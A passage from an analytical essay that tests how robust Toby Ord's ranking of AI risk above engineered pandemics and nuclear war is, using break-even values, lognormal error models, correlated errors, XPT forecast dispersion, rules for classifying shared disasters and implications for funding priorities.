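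If the nuclear forecasts stay the same, the superforecasters' break-even c for nuclear war rises from 9.5% to 25%, and the gap ratio from 5 to about 14. For the specialists, the break-even c rises from 37.5% to 75%, and the gap ratio from 5.5 to 11. These higher values apply to someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2070. Nuclear war could still match AI in principle, but only if a quarter of nuclear catastrophes (using the superforecasters' numbers) or three quarters (using the specialists') left almost nobody alive.

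## How uncertainty and counting rules affect the order

Ord said each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. A break-even value shows how large an error would change the order, but not how likely such an error is. Readers can calculate that likelihood from the gap ratios if they assume how large such errors usually are.

The order also depends on how risks are categorized. If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic could count as an AI risk or a pandemic risk. Moving enough of these cases from one category to the other would change the ranking, even without new evidence.

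### Turning a gap ratio into a chance

Researchers might eventually learn enough to replace each of Ord's figures with a much better one. A lognormal distribution with Ord's figure as its median can represent the possible replacements. This assumes that the new figure is equally likely to be higher or lower, and that one three times as high is as likely as one a third as high. On a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten, the distribution is an ordinary bell curve.

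The standard deviation, σ, measures the width of that curve in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If σ is 0.5, about two thirds of the possible replacements are within a factor of 3.2 of the original figure, which is close to the factor of 3 that Ord allowed. For AI, that range runs from 3.2% to 32%.

The chance of a reversal depends on how large the gap is compared with the errors. On this scale, a gap ratio of 3 is a distance of log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48. Two independent errors of typical size σ combine to a typical size of √2 × σ, so the gap, measured in standard deviations, is

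z = log₁₀(gap ratio) ÷ (√2 × σ)

With σ at 0.5, z is 0.67 for engineered pandemics. 25% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so pandemics have about a 25% chance of overtaking AI. For nuclear war, which has a gap ratio of 100, z is 2.8 and the chance is about 0.2%.

MichaelA suspected that errors of a factor of 10 or more were realistic. Setting σ to an order of magnitude raises the chance of exceeding AI risk to about 37% for pandemics and 8% for nuclear war. Two risks with the same median would each have a 50% chance of being the larger, so with errors that big, a threefold gap between medians is fairly weak evidence about the order.

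These percentages are only illustrations. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so with σ at 1 it gives a 16% chance that the AI risk exceeds 100%, which is impossible. The model also puts no cap on nuclear risk. Capping it at 5%, Ord's estimate of the chance of a full-scale war, would lower the 8% to about 7%.

### Errors that move together

So far we have treated the errors in the three estimates as independent, but they probably aren't. Someone who overestimates how fragile civilisation is will probably overestimate all three risks, and correcting that mistake would lower all three without necessarily changing their order.

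Forecasts from the XPT fit this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. If ρ is the correlation between two errors, their combined size falls from √2 × σ to

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

The table uses a correlation of 0.8, an assumption chosen to show the effect of a strong link.

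| σ, in orders of magnitude | Correlation | Chance that pandemics exceed AI | Chance that nuclear war exceeds AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% | less than 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 0 | 37% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 23% | 0.08% |

The 1 in a billion figure is not credible because it comes from the far tail of a bell curve, where the result depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. Even a small chance that the model is wrong would matter far more than the figure itself.

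The XPT result also describes differences between people, and one person's errors on different risks may be less closely linked. If Ord learned that governments respond to warnings better than he expected, he would probably lower his estimates for both AI and pandemics. If he learned that AI systems are easier to control than he thought, he would lower only the AI estimate.

Some discoveries could move AI risk and pandemic risk in opposite directions. AI systems that reliably obey their users would be less likely to take over but might be more useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen. With a correlation of −0.5 and the smaller σ, the chance that pandemics overtake AI rises to about 29%.

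### How widely forecasters disagree

Forecasters in the XPT disagreed by much more than either value of σ implies. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, converted every participant's extinction forecast for 2100 into an annual risk. The 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th for AI and 5,760 times the 5th for nuclear war. If the answers followed lognormal distributions, σ would be about 1.7 for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war.

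These ratios leave out the forecasters who answered exactly zero, 7 of 163 for AI and 10 of 161 for nuclear war. Grilo considers a zero unreasonable because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but he supposes these forecasters meant that the risk was astronomically low. Thirteen of the 161 nuclear forecasts, including the ten zeros, were lower than his own estimate of 6 in a trillion a year.

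Whether AI or nuclear war ranks as the greater risk depends on whether one compares the high or the low forecasts. At the 95th percentile, the annual AI risk is about 11 times the nuclear risk. At the 5th percentile, the nuclear risk is about 7 times the AI risk, perhaps because nuclear weapons already exist, while a sceptic can doubt that dangerous AI systems will ever be built.

The method of combining the answers makes less difference. AI ranks first whether one uses the median, the ordinary average or the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale). Its annual risk is 10 times the nuclear risk by the median and about 6 times by either of the other two methods.

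A σ of 1.7 measures disagreement within a crowd, including people who may have spent little time on the question, so it is too wide to describe what one informed person should believe. But it suggests that the AI estimate is less certain than the nuclear one. The simple model leaves this out because it gives every risk the same σ.

### Why Ord's present ranking does not change

One objection to this exercise is that Ord has already allowed for his uncertainty. *The Precipice* defines the probability of an existential catastrophe as the degree of belief humanity should have, given its best evidence. Ord described his AI figure as an average over a broad range of values. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% has an estimate of 10%, which doesn't need a further discount for uncertainty.

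The objection is right about the present ranking, because a 25% chance of reversal does not lower Ord's 10% estimate for AI or give him a reason to stop putting AI first. The 25% is a rough forecast of how often better evidence would reverse the order. A commenter on MichaelA's post similarly interpreted the factor of 3 as how far new information might lead Ord to change his estimates.

If every risk has the same σ, treating his figures as averages instead of medians doesn't change the gap ratios or the chances of reversal. The average of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, by a factor of about 1.9 when σ is 0.5, so all three medians would be lower by the same factor.

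It makes a large difference if AI is much the more uncertain risk. As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that research will show the AI risk to be only 1%, and a 10% chance that it will show it to be 91%. The present estimate is

90% × 1% + 10% × 91% = 10%

If the pandemic risk is known to be 3.3%, there is a 90% chance that pandemics will eventually rank first. AI is still the larger risk today by a factor of three, because the 10% chance of very bad news about AI accounts for nearly all of its average risk. Someone with these beliefs should rank AI first now but expect to rank pandemics first later.

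Evidence may be slow to change the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which people concerned about AI debated sceptics. The groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers looked for questions whose answers would soon reduce the disagreement, and expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one point. Ord's AI figure would have to fall by 6.7 points to match his figure for pandemics, so reversing the order may take many such answers or a much more decisive one.

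The two groups agreed more about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

### One disaster under two headings

Some disagreements about the ranking come from classifying disasters differently. In the forum discussion of 80,000 Hours' profile of nuclear weapons, one commenter suggested that most of the ways AI could cause extinction involve another hazard, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a failure of the food supply. Another thought essentially all of them do, because AI is a general-purpose technology. That commenter added that a broader category always has a higher risk. The risk from language models is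 smaller than the risk from AI, which is smaller than the risk from computers, but this doesn't make "computer risk" the best thing to work on.

According to Hadshar, the XPT forecasters suggested similar ways AI might cause a catastrophe, including biological weapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, nanobots and technologies that do not yet exist. The first two are also the risks being compared with AI.

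To see how much the label matters, let t be the number of percentage points that move from the AI estimate, A, to the rival estimate, R. The two are equal when A − t = R + t, which gives

t = (A − R) ÷ 2

Relabelling a third of Ord's AI risk, about 3.3 percentage points, as engineered pandemic risk would make both risks about 6.7%. Making nuclear war match AI would require relabelling about 5 points, half of the AI risk.

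Moving the shared cases is only one possible rule. The table shows the results of four rules if 3.3 points of the AI estimate come from disasters that involve a pandemic.

| Where the shared disasters count | AI | Engineered pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI only | 10% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Under pandemics only | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Half under each | 8.3% | 5% | 13.3% |
| Under both in full | 10% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

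The last row counts the same disasters twice, so its sum is too high. Double counting can leave a ranking unchanged even though it inflates the total. MIT Sloan reports a similar problem in a 2026 study in which AI experts estimated the probabilities of many kinds of harm. The researchers warned against adding the probabilities because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

### What Ord's AI figure could lose

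Whether 3.3 points are available to move depends on whether Ord's "unaligned AI" includes misuse, which MichaelA could not tell from the book.

If Ord's AI estimate covers only systems that seize control for themselves, it excludes terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, so there are no such cases to reclassify as pandemics. That leaves takeovers in which an AI system uses a disease as a weapon. For the two risks to match after reclassification, these takeovers would have to make up a third of the AI catastrophes in the estimate.

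A sensible rule would count cases in which an AI system uses a pathogen to take over the world as AI risk, not pandemic risk. If every pathogen were harmless, a terrorist who had planned to release one might have no other way to kill billions of people, but an AI system capable of taking over the world would probably have another weapon. Under this rule, the amount of risk that would have to be reclassified from AI to pandemics to make the two equal looks too large.

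The terrorist's case is harder to assign because the disaster requires both the AI system and the pathogen. Ord's pandemic estimate may already include such attacks, since he expected dangerous skills to spread. If so, counting them under AI would widen the gap. Williams and colleagues reported a fivefold rise in experts' epidemic forecast, which means that four in five of the epidemics the experts then expected would depend on AI. If the same share applied to Ord's 3.3%, moving those cases to AI would lower the pandemic risk to 0.7% and raise the AI risk to 12.7%, about 19 times as high. This is an extreme case, because few of the forecast epidemics would be existential.

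Nuclear war has the same ambiguity. Much of its danger may be indirect, and a war that led to a worse AI transition could count as either a nuclear or an AI risk. But moving 5 percentage points from AI to nuclear war would raise the nuclear risk to just over 5%, slightly more than the 5% chance Ord gives a full-scale nuclear war. To justify that, nearly every such war would have to end in an AI catastrophe, or AI would have to start wars that Ord's estimate leaves out.

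AI might also make nuclear war more likely, for example by undermining deterrence. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile guessed, with low confidence, that AI could account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years. Counting half of Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war as AI risk would hardly change his AI figure, but it would double the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk to about 200.

An analyst can avoid some of this trouble by choosing the categories before making estimates. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to sort all AGI-related catastrophes into non-overlapping classes. It then estimates how likely each class is, whether or not humans have lost control of the AI, and how likely humanity is to recover. This keeps the type of disaster separate from its cause, so a reader can group the results by either one without counting anything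 twice.

Someone deciding what to fund, however, is often right to count a shared disaster under both headings. If an attack needs both a helpful AI system and a supplier of synthetic genetic material, a better safeguard on the system or better screening by the supplier could prevent it. Each programme can be credited with the full benefit when considered alone, but a funder who pays for both can't add the two benefits together.

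### What a change of order would mean for priorities

Even a settled order would not say where the next dollar should go. The benefit of extra spending is roughly

risk × share of that risk the spending removes

The gap ratio is the break-even value here too. An extra million dollars does more good on engineered pandemics than on AI if it removes a share of pandemic risk more than three times as large as the share of AI risk it would remove. For nuclear war, the share must be more than 100 times as large. MichaelA made the same point about Ord's table, which mainly shows the size of each problem and gives little information about how easy the problem is to solve or how many people already work on it.

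Hadshar notes that the size of the AI risk would not matter if nobody could reduce it, and that a low risk might still deserve more money if current spending on it is low enough.

Before and after the tournament, XPT participants divided imaginary resources, including $50 billion and the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share every time, except that the superforecasters' final division of the $50 billion favoured nuclear weapons. The superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI at well under 1%, so they did not need to accept anything like Ord's 10% to give it priority. However, their answers date from 2022, and if they favoured AI because it was short of money, the case for prioritising it weakens as funding grows.

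Whether nuclear risk seems neglected depends on whose spending is counted. 80,000 Hours estimated current spending on reducing it at around $1 billion a year, adjusted for quality, with only about $30 million of that from philanthropists. A foundation might therefore find good projects that governments have missed, even though the field is not small.

Work on resilient foods, such as Denkenberger's research, shows how a much smaller risk might compete with AI for funding. People could produce these foods after a catastrophe had ruined normal harvests. Suppose, for illustration, that spending $100 million on them would halve the chance that humanity never recovers from a full-scale nuclear war, from 2% to 1%. Ord's estimate of nuclear risk would then fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. To achieve the same absolute reduction, $100 million spent on AI safety would have to lower the AI risk from 10% to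 9.95%, or by one part in 200.

The better use of the money depends on whether AI safety spending can achieve that, which the ranking of the two risks doesn't show. The assumption about food is generous, because Ord's 2% is mostly an allowance for effects that nobody has modelled, and extra food would help only with those that work through hunger. If the food removed a twentieth of the nuclear risk instead of half, AI safety would need to remove only one part in 2,000 to do as well. But the same food would also help after an asteroid impact or any other disaster that blocked the sun, and the nuclear figure doesn't include those benefits.
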